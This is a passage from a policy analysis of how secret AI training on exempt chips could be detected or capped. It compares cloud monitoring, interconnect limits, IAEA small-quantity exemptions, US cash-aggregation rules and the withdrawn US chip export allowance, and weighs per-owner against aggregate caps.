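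Smuggling cases offer some evidence. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Investigators can evidently uncover schemes of this size, but if Scher and colleagues are right that at least 100,000 H100s have been smuggled into China, many chips got through first. Investigators would have less time to discover secret training, because the finished model can be copied in minutes.

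Payments for small purchases, however, would not look odd. Rahman's two-site network needs $1.6 million of hardware, an ordinary order for a university or a medium-sized firm. A state could also pay from a secret budget, and no bank would report the payment.

### Rented chips

A developer who rents chips leaves records with the companies that own them. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to use those records to detect a run that someone has divided among several accounts or cloud companies. They make five assumptions:

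1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
2. These companies can measure each job's computing, connection speed and data traffic without reading the customer's code.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
5. A developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

The authors consider the second and third close to current practice. The fourth is mostly a proposal, and they expect politics to be a bigger obstacle than technology.

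The method has two stages. The first compares each job with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. The threshold for total operations is deliberately low. If the law applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs from 10²⁴ FLOP.

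In the second stage, the system adds up a customer's flagged jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time if they exchange a lot of data. Suppose a customer runs 25 jobs of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one after the other. Each is a twentieth of the legal threshold, but together they come to 1.25 × 10²⁶, so the system would mark the customer for inspection. It would also mark the customer if the jobs' combined speed were high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

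This should work well against a frontier run split into a few large pieces, but less well against one split into many small ones. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in three years takes about 1,000 H100s at the speed MIRI assumes, so an account that rents 16 would be far below the speed threshold and would take two years to reach even 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding up such accounts also requires knowing that the same developer is behind them. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that detection becomes harder if the pieces can be small, and that it fails if they can train with almost no exchange of data.

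They did not test their argument on real cloud records. They argue that even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave enough traffic to notice. By the earlier arithmetic, each machine in the Covenant-72B run sent over 4,000 times less data than ordinary training with 32-bit numbers would (30 local steps × 146-fold compression), so some of the traffic they were counting on is already gone. They would accept many false alarms because, they say, few customers can afford frontier training. A lower legal threshold would cover far more customers and make false alarms a much greater burden.

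Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that cloud companies would struggle to detect split runs without sharing information, and that work on customer checks was moving too slowly. An American rule of November 2026 addresses a small part of this problem. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will give a company based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership and, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), must treat missing information as a warning sign. Seferis and Fist need records of this kind, but the rule doesn't set up a shared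 system for adding together jobs at different cloud companies.

### Limiting the connections between chips

Authorities could also try to make secret training impractical on chips they already monitor. Training requires much more communication between machines than running a finished model does. A limit on communication, set between those two levels, could allow a company to serve customers but stop it from training.

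Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a small version with two machines, each containing two older NVIDIA A100 chips. They measured the traffic between the machines during different kinds of work:

| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Answering text requests | About 10 kilobytes a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
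| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| DiLoCo with 500 local steps | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |

The proposed limit was 1 megabyte a second. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still far exceeded the limit and set off the alarm. Loading a model onto the machines also exceeded the limit, so a working system would need an exception for loading.

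The test did not include compressed updates, which matter more for today's decentralised runs. In the Covenant-72B run, one update was about 2 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte a second, sending it would take 33 minutes and downloading 19 others would take more than ten hours, while each round had 20 minutes of training. The run would have taken about 30 times as long. A strict limit could therefore still work against large models, but it would slow smaller ones much less.

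The experiment is direct evidence that the traffic patterns differ, at least on four chips with small models, but not that the limit would stop someone determined to evade it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their software easy to fool because it runs on machines that the monitored company controls. They also warn that reinforcement learning may not exceed such a limit, since most of its work is generating answers. That makes the method less promising for enforcing MIRI's ban on large post-training runs.

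The larger problem is that nobody would monitor exempt hardware, so the limit would have to be built into the chips, and current chips don't have one. Rahman considered slowing internet connections instead. He thinks this would be highly effective against private actors, but he rejects it because the burden on ordinary users would be extreme.

### Testing the search

No authority has tried to find a training network made up of small sites, so a government could learn a lot from a trial. One team could place 40 small clusters among several hundred ordinary sites whose owners had agreed to take part, and use the clusters to train a small, harmless model. A second team would look for the clusters using sales records, a limited number of inspections and a reward for informants, as a real authority would.

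The organisers should record how long the first discovery took, how many other sites it led to and how many innocent owners the investigators accused. They should also ask Rahman and other experts for numerical predictions beforehand, because ratings such as "high" and "medium" are too vague to test. If the investigators found none of the 40 sites, the true chance of finding any one such site would probably be below about 7 per cent. The trial would be a weaker test of whether informants come forward, since people who know an operation is legal have less reason to report it.

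Cloud companies could run a similar trial by splitting a training job among themselves and checking whether Seferis and Fist's method flagged it. They would also need to test the method on ordinary customers' jobs to count false alarms. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want tests of connection limits on modern hardware, with more varied workloads and people trying to defeat the system.

An audit of past chip sales would probably be the cheapest test, and it could begin before any treaty. Officials would choose chips at random from manufacturers' records and ask the owners to show where those chips are now. If they found all 3,000 chips in a sample, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a thousand were missing.

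## How existing rules stop small exemptions from adding up

Regulators dealt with small amounts that add up long before AI chips existed. A laboratory may need a few grams of plutonium, and a shop deposits its takings every day. Inspecting or reporting all of this would waste a lot of effort, but enough exempt plutonium can make a bomb, and enough small deposits can hide a large sum. The nuclear and banking rules are decades old, while those for AI chips and AI training are recent, and the United States has already withdrawn two of the recent ones.

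### Nuclear material

States without nuclear weapons agree to inspections when they join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its agreements with them on a model text known as INFCIRC/153, which the *NPT Briefing Book* (2026) reprints. Under paragraph 37, a state can ask the IAEA to exempt small quantities of nuclear material from safeguards, meaning the accounting and inspections that normally apply. The total exempt in the whole state may not "at any time" exceed:

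- 1 kilogram of special fissionable material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium and slightly depleted uranium;
- 20 tonnes of more heavily depleted uranium;
- 20 tonnes of thorium.

The IAEA's Board of Governors can raise these amounts, but only for all states alike.

The kilogram is a weighted total. Plutonium counts in full. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, and weaker uranium counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. One kilogram of uranium therefore uses up:

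- 0.9 kilograms of the allowance at 90 per cent enrichment;
- 0.2 kilograms at 20 per cent;
- 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125 kilograms at 5 per cent.

A state could exempt 80 kilograms of 5 per cent uranium but only 1.1 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium. H100-equivalents serve a similar purpose for chips, but they are directly proportional to speed, with no discount for chips that are less useful for training.

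The one-kilogram cap on exempt plutonium covers the whole state, so dividing the material among more laboratories doesn't increase the amount that can be exempt. Ten laboratories with 100 grams each reach the cap, as do a thousand with one gram each. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, so a thief who gathered all of a state's exempt plutonium would have an eighth of that. But each state has its own cap, so eight states could have 8 kilograms exempt between them.

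Under paragraph 38, safeguards apply again to exempt material if it is going to be processed or stored together with safeguarded material. The paragraph doesn't cover combining exempt batches with each other, and it doesn't need to, because all of them together are still under the cap. A chip rule with no cap on the total has to prohibit combining exempt chips, as MIRI's draft does, and then somebody has to detect violations.

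Paragraph 36 exempts some material without a cap, such as gram quantities in instrument sensors and recoverable material in non-nuclear uses. These exemptions resemble one for gaming cards because they depend on the type of material or its use.

The IAEA knows from the start about nuclear material exempted from safeguards, because the state has to request the exemption. The accounts show each exemption as a decrease in the safeguarded inventory and each return to safeguards as an increase. In the United States, the government makes the request, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then notifies the company that holds the material, according to NRC's *IAEA Nuclear Material Exemptions and Terminations*.

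The IAEA's 1997 model Additional Protocol, which states accept separately, also requires them to declare the quantities, uses and locations of material exempt under paragraph 37 and to update the declaration every year. Inspectors can visit those locations, usually with at least 24 hours' notice.

The protocol also adds up small amounts of raw uranium, which needs much more processing before it is any use in a weapon. An importer might bring in several shipments for non-nuclear purposes, each below 10 tonnes. The state has to declare them once they exceed 10 tonnes in a year. For uranium already in the country, the state reports every location with more than 10 tonnes, and it adds up the smaller ones only if they hold more than 1 tonne each:

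- Six sites with 2 tonnes each hold 12 tonnes, and the state has to report the total.
- Twelve sites with 0.9 tonnes each hold 10.8 tonnes, and the state has nothing to report.

Even the nuclear rules leave some small holdings uncounted, but only of the least dangerous material. The paragraph 37 cap on plutonium includes holdings of any size.

### Cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they total more than $10,000 paid in, or more than $10,000 taken out, in one business day. The bank must include transactions at all its domestic branches and treat weekend deposits as if they arrived on the next business day, so customers don't get an extra allowance for the weekend.

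The Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 in cash into his own account and, later the same day, $6,000 into his employer's. If the bank knows about both deposits, it must report $11,000 in cash, although the money belongs to two different customers. The test is what the institution knows. In another case before FinCEN, a customer gave $7,000 to each of two agents of a money-transfer company to send to the same person. The company knew about both payments, although neither agent knew about the other's.

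Holdings are harder to add up when they are split among front companies. FinCEN considered three separately incorporated businesses with the same main owner, where one business paid the staff of all three from its account. It said that common ownership alone didn't determine whether the bank should add up their cash, which depended on all the facts and circumstances. A regulator who counted chips by owner would face the same question about related companies, and would usually know less about them than their bank does.

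The regulation requires each bank to add up one person's cash transactions at that bank in a single day. A customer who deposits $9,000 at each of three banks stays below the limit at all of them, and no bank has the information to add the deposits together. Congress therefore made it a crime, under 31 U.S.C. § 5324, to split transactions in order to avoid a report, even if the money is honestly earned. Prosecutors have to prove that purpose, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what the shop takes in commits no offence.

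The bank also keeps records of deposits that are too small to report, so investigators who become suspicious later can still find the pattern. No rule requires an owner of exempt chips to keep a comparable record of what the chips computed.

The banking threshold was already $10,000 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), and it was still $10,000 in August 2026. Inflation reduces the real value of $10,000, so the banking rule gets stricter over time if nobody changes it, whereas a fixed exemption for chips gets looser as algorithms improve.

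### The yearly allowance for AI chips

The closest precedent for an AI hardware exemption was in force for four months, and exporters never had to comply with the rule that contained it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. It divided the world into close allies, countries under arms embargoes (including China) and all other countries. Each country in the last group had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

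TPP multiplies a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed each customer outside the embargoed countries to receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In H100s, that is:

- 989 × 16 ≈ 15,824 TPP for one H100
- 26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 H100s a year

BIS had clearly anticipated splitting. All shipments to a customer counted towards one total, however many exporters or intermediaries were involved. BIS treated the ultimate parent company as the customer, so a firm couldn't get a second allowance by setting up a subsidiary. Before anything shipped, the customer had to certify that it hadn't used up its allowance, and BIS received a copy. The customer had to tell BIS when it reached the limit, and exporters had to give notice before any shipment of 3.2 million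 TPP, about 200 H100s. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, added that nobody could use the exception to sell through distributors or to transfer chips within a country.

The same notice called these quantities "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". That was reasonable for one customer in one year. 1,700 H100s running at the speed MIRI assumes perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, a tenth of the Grok 4 estimate. But ten customers working together could match that estimate in about a year if they lost no efficiency, and each customer's site would be a hundred times the size of MIRI's exempt cluster.

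The allowance also limited yearly deliveries rather than total holdings. A customer that took its full allowance every year would have 5,100 H100s after three years. The nuclear cap limits how much exempt plutonium a state can have "at any time", so a state can't exceed it by adding a little each year.

A bigger gap was that small orders didn't count towards the country's quota, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains. The exception capped each owner's imports but not the total, so thirty customers with full allowances could import 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the whole quota, without using any of it.

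The Trump administration considered lowering the allowance to 500 H100s, according to InnovationAus' *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*. Importing as much as the quota would then have taken 100 customers instead of 30. A network of front companies would have been more work to set up, but the lower limit wouldn't have capped their combined imports.

### Front companies and the end of the rule

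An allowance for each parent company depends on knowing who the parent is. IAPS, a think tank that studied chip smuggling into China, described two possible patterns, one of which involves many shell companies buying small quantities from distributors. The exception ruled out distributors, which would have closed that route on paper, but a shell company could still have ordered directly and signed the certificate. If each shell had a different nominal owner, BIS would have seen many small customers, each within its allowance.

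Tom's Hardware reports that American authorities have uncovered several schemes to send NVIDIA chips to China. Some used shell entities or false shipping declarations, and in others people removed the chips from servers after an inspection. According to the same article, officials became interested in Megaspeed, a company Singapore was investigating for possible export violations, when they noticed that the chips it had imported did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. That comparison requires both a record of deliveries and a declaration of where the chips are. A rule that exempts small holdings from registration provides at most the record of deliveries.

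The exception was never tested in practice. Exporters were due to comply with the diffusion rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The AI company Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had asked the government to keep the rule and strengthen it, partly to reduce smuggling. BIS promised a replacement, but by July Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* was reporting that there might not be one.

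The withdrawal removed both the country quotas and the yearly allowance. The older controls that remain depend mainly on the type of chip and where it is going. For China, exporters need a licence for most high-performance AI chips, according to the Compute Law Blog. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications case by case for direct exports of chips below 21,000 TPP and below a set memory speed. Those limits apply to each chip, and whether an exporter needs a licence doesn't depend on the size of the order. By contrast, the November 2026 rule on remote access applies a threshold to a total, set at about 750 H100s.

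Consumer cards have separate exceptions, which cover chips that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres. These exceptions are older than the diffusion rule, which only amended them, so they didn't depend on its survival. Under the text in BIS (2025), an exporter sending such chips to China or another embargoed destination had to notify the government 25 days in advance. The notice had to list every approval for the same customer in the past 12 months and state whether the chips would go into a computing cluster and, if so, the finished cluster's total TPP. An official could therefore consider a shipment of gaming cards together with the customer's earlier approvals and the cluster it would join. The companion exception for the rest of the world did not require this notice.

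### Counting clusters or counting models

President Biden's revoked order of October 2023 used both methods. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it separately required companies to report large clusters. Zach Harned, a lawyer at Fenwick, describes the cluster test in Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. A cluster had to meet all of these conditions:

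- it was in a single data centre;
- its network carried more than 100 gigabits a second;
- it could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

Meeting the last condition takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. A company with 120,000 in one data centre would have had to report the cluster. If it had split them equally between two linked data centres, it would not have had to report them, because each site was a separate cluster of about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. NVIDIA's two-site test suggests that the split might have slowed the company's training by only a few per cent.

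The single-site condition didn't affect the requirement to report large models, because that threshold applied wherever the training took place. But as Harned points out, under the order's clause on models that could help with malicious cyber activity, 10²⁶ operations counted only if they took place on a cluster in one data centre. A run split between two sites would have fallen outside that clause, however large. California's vetoed SB 1047 kept the same speed thresholds but dropped the single-site condition.

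The two laws now in force on the largest models, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, avoid the problem because they do not regulate clusters. The EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

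In Rahman's network of 34 exempt sites, each site would contribute less than a tenth of the European threshold for training compute, but the developer would have the same duties as if it had trained the model at a single site. Dividing the hardware among more sites or owners doesn't change the model's total compute, so counting compute per model closes the loophole as a matter of law.

A developer can still divide the work over time, because a rule that counts compute per model has to define where one model ends and the next begins. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later spends another 3 × 10²⁵ on further training. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether the 2023 order counted the further training. They recommended counting further training once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute.

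Models that learn from other models raise the same problem. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs can be much better than its own compute suggests, and Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for savings of up to a factor of ten. Scattered projects can benefit from this too, as INTELLECT-1 did. The EU has some protection because its compute threshold only creates a presumption, and the European Commission can use benchmarks and other evidence to identify a powerful model below the threshold.

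### What officials can find out

Officials can apply a threshold on the model only if they know the model exists. European officials can learn about a company's large model because the company wants customers, and outsiders can then estimate the compute from what it publishes. At the end of 2024, Epoch AI's public list had about 20 models that appeared to be above 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who trains in secret on exempt hardware and keeps the model for private use doesn't sell or publish anything that would reveal it. The threshold therefore works much better for regulating commercial products than for enforcing a ban.

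The existing rules differ in whose amounts they add up, in what records they use and in who has to come forward.

| Rule | Whose amounts it adds up | Record | Who has to declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA exemptions (paragraph 37) | One state's, at any time | The state's nuclear accounts | The state, which requests the exemption |
| US cash reports | One person's, at one bank in one day | The bank's transactions | The bank |
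| US low-volume chip exception (withdrawn) | One parent company's, in one year | Shipments and certificates | The customer and the exporter |
| US order of 2023, clusters (revoked) | One data centre's | The company's own records | The company with the cluster |
| EU AI Act and California's SB 53 | One model's | The developer's own records | The developer |

The rules most likely to catch a split involve someone other than the person who might want to hide it. A bank gains little by concealing a customer's deposits and risks a penalty for doing so. The IAEA can compare a state's accounts with what its inspectors find. Under the chip exception, BIS would have received documents from both the seller and the buyer, so a false statement by one might not have matched the other's.

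The laws that count compute per model have no such second party when developers own their chips. The developer must declare the run and may be the only one who knows how much compute it used. When a developer rents chips, the cloud company can fill the bank's role. When the chips are exempt and privately owned, the seller is usually the last outsider with a record, and that record goes out of date as soon as somebody resells them. The nuclear accounts deal with resale by recording transfers as well as purchases, and the chip exception dealt with it by not covering transfers within a country.

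Declarations also require someone who can report the total. A state can report for every laboratory on its territory, and a parent company can report for its subsidiaries. At least 70 accounts contributed to Covenant-72B, but anyone could calculate the total training computation because its developers published the size of the model and the amount of training text. In a network that nobody controls overall, each contributor might know only their own share, and no one would have both the duty to report the total and the means to calculate it.

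## Per-owner caps, aggregate caps and other changes to the exemption

MIRI's draft agreement lets owners keep small stocks of chips and forbids certain uses of them, but it doesn't require anyone to add up the exempt chips. A regulator who finds these rules too weak could cap what one owner may hold, cap the total, lower the limit on each cluster, register every sale, or require makers to build limits into new chips. The table compares these changes, and two rules already in the draft, by what each would prevent, whom it would burden and what officials would need to enforce it.

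| Rule | What it prevents | Who bears the burden | What officials need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on joining exempt clusters (in the draft) | Joint use, but not holding many small stocks | Almost nobody | Proof that the sites work together |
| Memory limit (added in 2026) | Large models on small sites | Owners of older AI chips, perhaps rendering studios | An inventory of each site |
| Per-owner cap | One owner with many sites | Universities and firms with several offices | A register of owners and of who controls them |
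| Aggregate cap | A pool big enough for a given training run | Anyone who wants a chip once the cap is full | A count of all chips outside declared facilities |
| Limit of 8 instead of 16 | Little directly, but doubles the sites needed | Small laboratories and firms | A way to find even smaller clusters |
| Registration of all sales | Nothing directly, but supports both caps | Buyers and sellers of AI chips | Reports of resales as well as first sales |
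| Limits built into chips | Unlicensed use of new chips | Every buyer of a new chip | Secure chips that nobody makes yet |

### What the draft already forbids

The draft lets owners keep small stocks of chips outside declared facilities if they don't join these stocks together, rotate them between sites or use them for banned training. It also bars governments from splitting a covered cluster to escape the limit.

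Because these clauses forbid acts rather than possession, a firm with 16 H100s in each of ten towns may keep all 160 as long as it doesn't join them. Inspectors who found all ten sites would still have to show that the machines had worked on one model. The clause on splitting wouldn't help them much, because it covers only clusters that already exist, and a firm could buy used chips and send them straight to ten towns without ever having a cluster to split.

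The draft might already cover the ten rooms, because it defines a covered chip cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, and 160 chips with one owner are literally a set. But the draft explains only what a networked cluster is. "Any set" must mean something narrower than its literal reading, which would also cover 17 chips belonging to 17 strangers and leave nothing exempt.

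The rest of the text suggests that the definition refers to chips in one place. Scher and colleagues give the example of three servers in the same building, and describe the rule as a ban on large concentrations of chips outside monitored facilities. They also discuss training across several sets that are each below the limit, and there they treat separate sites as separate sets. MIRI read the definition the same way when it looked for loopholes in 2026. A government that wanted to count by owner would do better to say so, for instance by covering all AI chips that one person owns or controls, wherever they are.

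The draft also tells governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. The commentary limits this to sales above one H100-equivalent, but the article itself does not. An RTX 4090 gaming card is about a sixth of an H100-equivalent, so ordinary purchases of consumer cards would not be monitored. The sale of a single NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip with about a third of an H100's speed, would also go unmonitored.

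The commentary doesn't specify whether the threshold applies to each chip, each sale or each buyer's purchases over time. If it applies to each sale, a buyer could stay below it by placing many small orders, just as some depositors split up cash deposits. Adding up each buyer's orders would prevent this, but it would require the same records as a per-owner cap.

### The memory limit

The original draft measured clusters only by speed. Rahman found that this left a gap, because memory determines how large a model each site can hold. An A100 can have as much memory as an H100, so a site with 50 A100s could stay below the speed limit and hold 4,000 gigabytes, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. A cluster is now covered if it exceeds either limit.

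The change cuts the number of A100s at an exempt site from 50 to 16. Rahman estimates that it also reduces the largest model one site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer who wants a better model must then overtrain a model of that size or split a larger one between sites, and both waste compute.

In its announcement, MIRI claims that the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. In the full paper, a month later, Rahman estimates an increase of about 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Both expect the developer to need about five times as many sites. With Rahman's cost increase, his 34-site network would grow to about 170 sites and need $46 million of hardware instead of $31 million. The developer would have many more sites to hide, but each would hold only about $270,000 of hardware.

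His other results suggest that the limit often makes less difference than this:

- His two-site network, which passes MIRI's own ban for $1.6 million, uses clusters of 16 H100s. They have exactly 1,280 gigabytes each, so the new limit doesn't touch them.
- The same is true of the $3.8 billion network that reaches 10²⁶ FLOP.
- At 10²⁵ FLOP, the cheapest network uses clusters above the memory limit if connections run at 100 megabits a second. At 300 megabits or a gigabit, it uses clusters within the limit and costs less, at $19 million or $13 million.

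Rahman points out that a fast connection costs almost nothing compared with the hardware at each site. The 50 per cent increase therefore applies mainly to a developer who has spent $900,000 on a site's chips but still uses ordinary broadband. The memory limit is still worth having because it closes an obvious gap and, in Rahman's rating, places a low burden on others. He rates its effect as medium against both private actors and states, but it does not address the cheapest way to break MIRI's ban.

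#### Which memory counts

The announcement describes the new limit as a limit on high-bandwidth memory, which most data-centre AI chips use. The agreement's text uses the broader term "accelerator memory". Gaming cards generally use a different kind of memory, called GDDR, so the wording determines whether the limit applies to them.

The agreement's wording counts all accelerator memory, so 54 cards with 24 gigabytes each exceed the memory limit. The announcement's wording counts only high-bandwidth memory, which these cards lack, so an owner is exempt until reaching the speed limit at 96 cards. A small animation studio with four such cards in each of 14 workstations has 56, and would have to register under the agreement's wording but not under the announcement's. Rahman expects rendering farms with GDDR memory to remain exempt, which fits only the announcement's wording.

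The studio could keep rendering. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent research lists graphics and physics simulation among the harmless uses that such rules are not meant to restrict. But under the draft, the studio's cards would still have to be kept in a declared facility, and inspectors could ask what they were being used for. The same requirements would apply to an internet café with 54 powerful gaming computers in one room.

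A regulator could avoid this by counting only high-bandwidth memory, but networks of gaming cards could then hold larger models at each site. There is still little evidence that large models can be trained on such cards, so the narrower wording seems better for now. Whichever wording is chosen, the agreement should specify which memory counts. It should also specify the threshold, because one sentence in Rahman's paper gives it as 4,000 gigabytes, while his recommendation and the amended draft both use 1,280.

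### A cap for each owner

Under a per-owner cap, owning too many exempt chips would itself break the rule. If nobody could hold more than 16 exempt H100-equivalents in total, the firm with ten rooms would be in violation as soon as it acquired its seventeenth. Inspectors would only need to show that the same firm owned the chips in all the rooms. They wouldn't need to prove that the rooms worked together or catch them during a training run.

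This requires a register of owners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one in which owners report their chips and where they keep them, and the entry is updated after every sale. It rates such a register as highly feasible within a year. It also suggests registering data centres that use more than a megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. The holdings at issue here are about a sixtieth of that size, so a register of those data centres would include none of them.

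#### Front companies

Owners could get around a per-owner cap by combining their chips. By the earlier estimates, a one-year run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes three full exempt holdings, so three cooperating firms could do it without any of them exceeding a cap of 16. A run the size of Grok 4's takes about 5,300 holdings, and finding 5,300 owners who will all keep a secret is much harder. The cap would therefore be a stronger obstacle to a frontier run than to a smaller run that still breaches MIRI's ban.

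Officials can make front companies harder to use by asking who controls each buyer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes customer checks that cover a company's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it), key staff and stated purpose. It rates these checks as feasible in the near term for large-scale cloud customers. Chip sellers could ask the same questions, though a false answer from a small company with a plausible business would be hard to spot.

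A per-owner cap also wouldn't prevent an open network like Covenant-72B, in which every contributor really is a separate owner. The ban on joining clusters would still apply to such a network, and its organisers would have trouble denying its purpose. The cap complements the ban by covering a single owner who denies that its sites are connected.

#### Rented chips

Cloud customers are less of a problem under MIRI's draft, because the cloud company's large clusters would already be in declared facilities where inspectors could check their use. A national law with no inspections would have to decide how to count rented chips. If rented chips counted only towards the cloud company's total, a customer could rent thousands without using any of its own allowance.

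A cap on the number of chips held at one time doesn't suit rentals well. At the speed MIRI assumes, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s. A customer can use those hours by renting 16 chips for two years or 1,600 chips for a little over a week. A limit on chip-hours would treat both rentals the same.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains how cloud companies could measure a customer's computing use. They would multiply the size of the rented cluster by the length of the rental to get a "compute budget", the most the customer could have used. Each company could warn the authorities when a customer reached a set share of the limit, without reading any code or data. Companies would still need the shared records that Seferis and Fist call for to detect a customer who splits a training run among several of them.

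#### Universities

A university is often a single legal person with many separate laboratories. If ten departments each kept eight H100s in a different building, no group of eight would be a covered cluster, but the university would own 80 H100s, five times a per-owner cap of 16.

Counting each department as an owner would solve the university's problem but create a loophole, because a company could also divide itself into departments. A better approach might be to let recognised institutions exceed the cap if they declare every site and name someone responsible for it. They would have to keep an inventory, which many already do for insurance and accounting, but they wouldn't have to move their machines. Inspectors would then know the location of 80 chips they would otherwise know nothing about.

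### A cap on the total

An aggregate cap limits the whole exempt pool, regardless of how many companies own the chips. It also addresses the risk most directly, since the danger, according to Scher and colleagues, comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock.

The size of the cap follows from the formula for holdings, turned around:

- Cap = training compute to prevent in a year ÷ (one H100's compute in a year × efficiency factor)

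MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation give one H100 about 3.12 × 10²² FLOP a year. With the efficiency factors from Rahman's simulator, two of the caps would be:

- For 10²⁵ FLOP: 10²⁵ ÷ (3.12 × 10²² × 0.37) ≈ 870 H100-equivalents
- For 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.12 × 10²² × 0.15) ≈ 107,000 H100-equivalents

The table repeats the calculation for each threshold and shows how far the answer depends on the losses.

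| Training compute to prevent | Cap if nothing is lost | Efficiency factor | Cap with that factor | Full exempt holdings | Same speed in RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 32 | 0.80 | 40 | 2.5 | 240 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (European threshold) | 320 | 0.37 | 870 | 54 | 5,200 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (Californian threshold) | 3,200 | 0.39 | 8,200 | 510 | 49,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4 estimate) | 16,000 | 0.15 | 107,000 | 6,700 | 640,000 |

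An aggregate cap at MIRI's threshold would effectively abolish the exemption, because it would allow only 40 H100-equivalents worldwide, or two and a half holdings. Even the European threshold would allow only 54 holdings, fewer than one for every three countries. An aggregate cap makes more sense for a limit set at the frontier, where it would leave thousands of small laboratories unaffected.

The frontier cap of 107,000 chips is uncertain because it relies on Rahman's factor of 0.15, which comes from a network of 625 sites. That many chips would fill about 6,700 exempt holdings, which is closer to the size of his 4,706-site network. The larger network has a factor of 0.39 because it is organised differently, and using that factor lowers the cap to about 41,000 chips.

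The cap can be higher if scattered training is inefficient, so a regulator who overestimates the losses will set it too high. Developers are also likely to reduce the losses over time. A cautious regulator would start near the values in the no-loss column and raise the cap only if large experiments showed that scattered training was inefficient. The cap would also have to be halved if a secret run could last two years.

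#### Gaming cards would fill the cap

Nobody has published a reliable count of gaming cards fast enough to help train a large model. As a useful lower bound, Kryś and colleagues report that Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak, which provided about 94 per cent of its computing speed. Those cards were older and mostly much slower than an RTX 4090, but they came from the volunteers of a single project.

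The cap for 10²⁵ FLOP equals about 5,200 RTX 4090s, less than 2 per cent of the number of cards in that project. Gamers' cards alone would use it up, leaving no room for laboratories. The cap for a Grok 4-sized run equals about 640,000 RTX 4090s, or 250,000 with the higher efficiency factor. Gaming cards worldwide very probably exceed that cap too, since manufacturers sell them by the million.

An aggregate cap therefore can't count gaming cards at their full speed. A regulator could leave them out, but then the cap wouldn't cover networks of gaming cards. It could instead count them at a discount, as nuclear rules do with weakly enriched uranium. The right discount depends on how much efficiency is lost when hundreds of thousands of home computers train one model, and estimates of that loss differ too widely to set a number. It seems more honest to leave the cards out for now and watch what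 decentralised projects achieve with them than to invent a discount.

#### Counting what is left over

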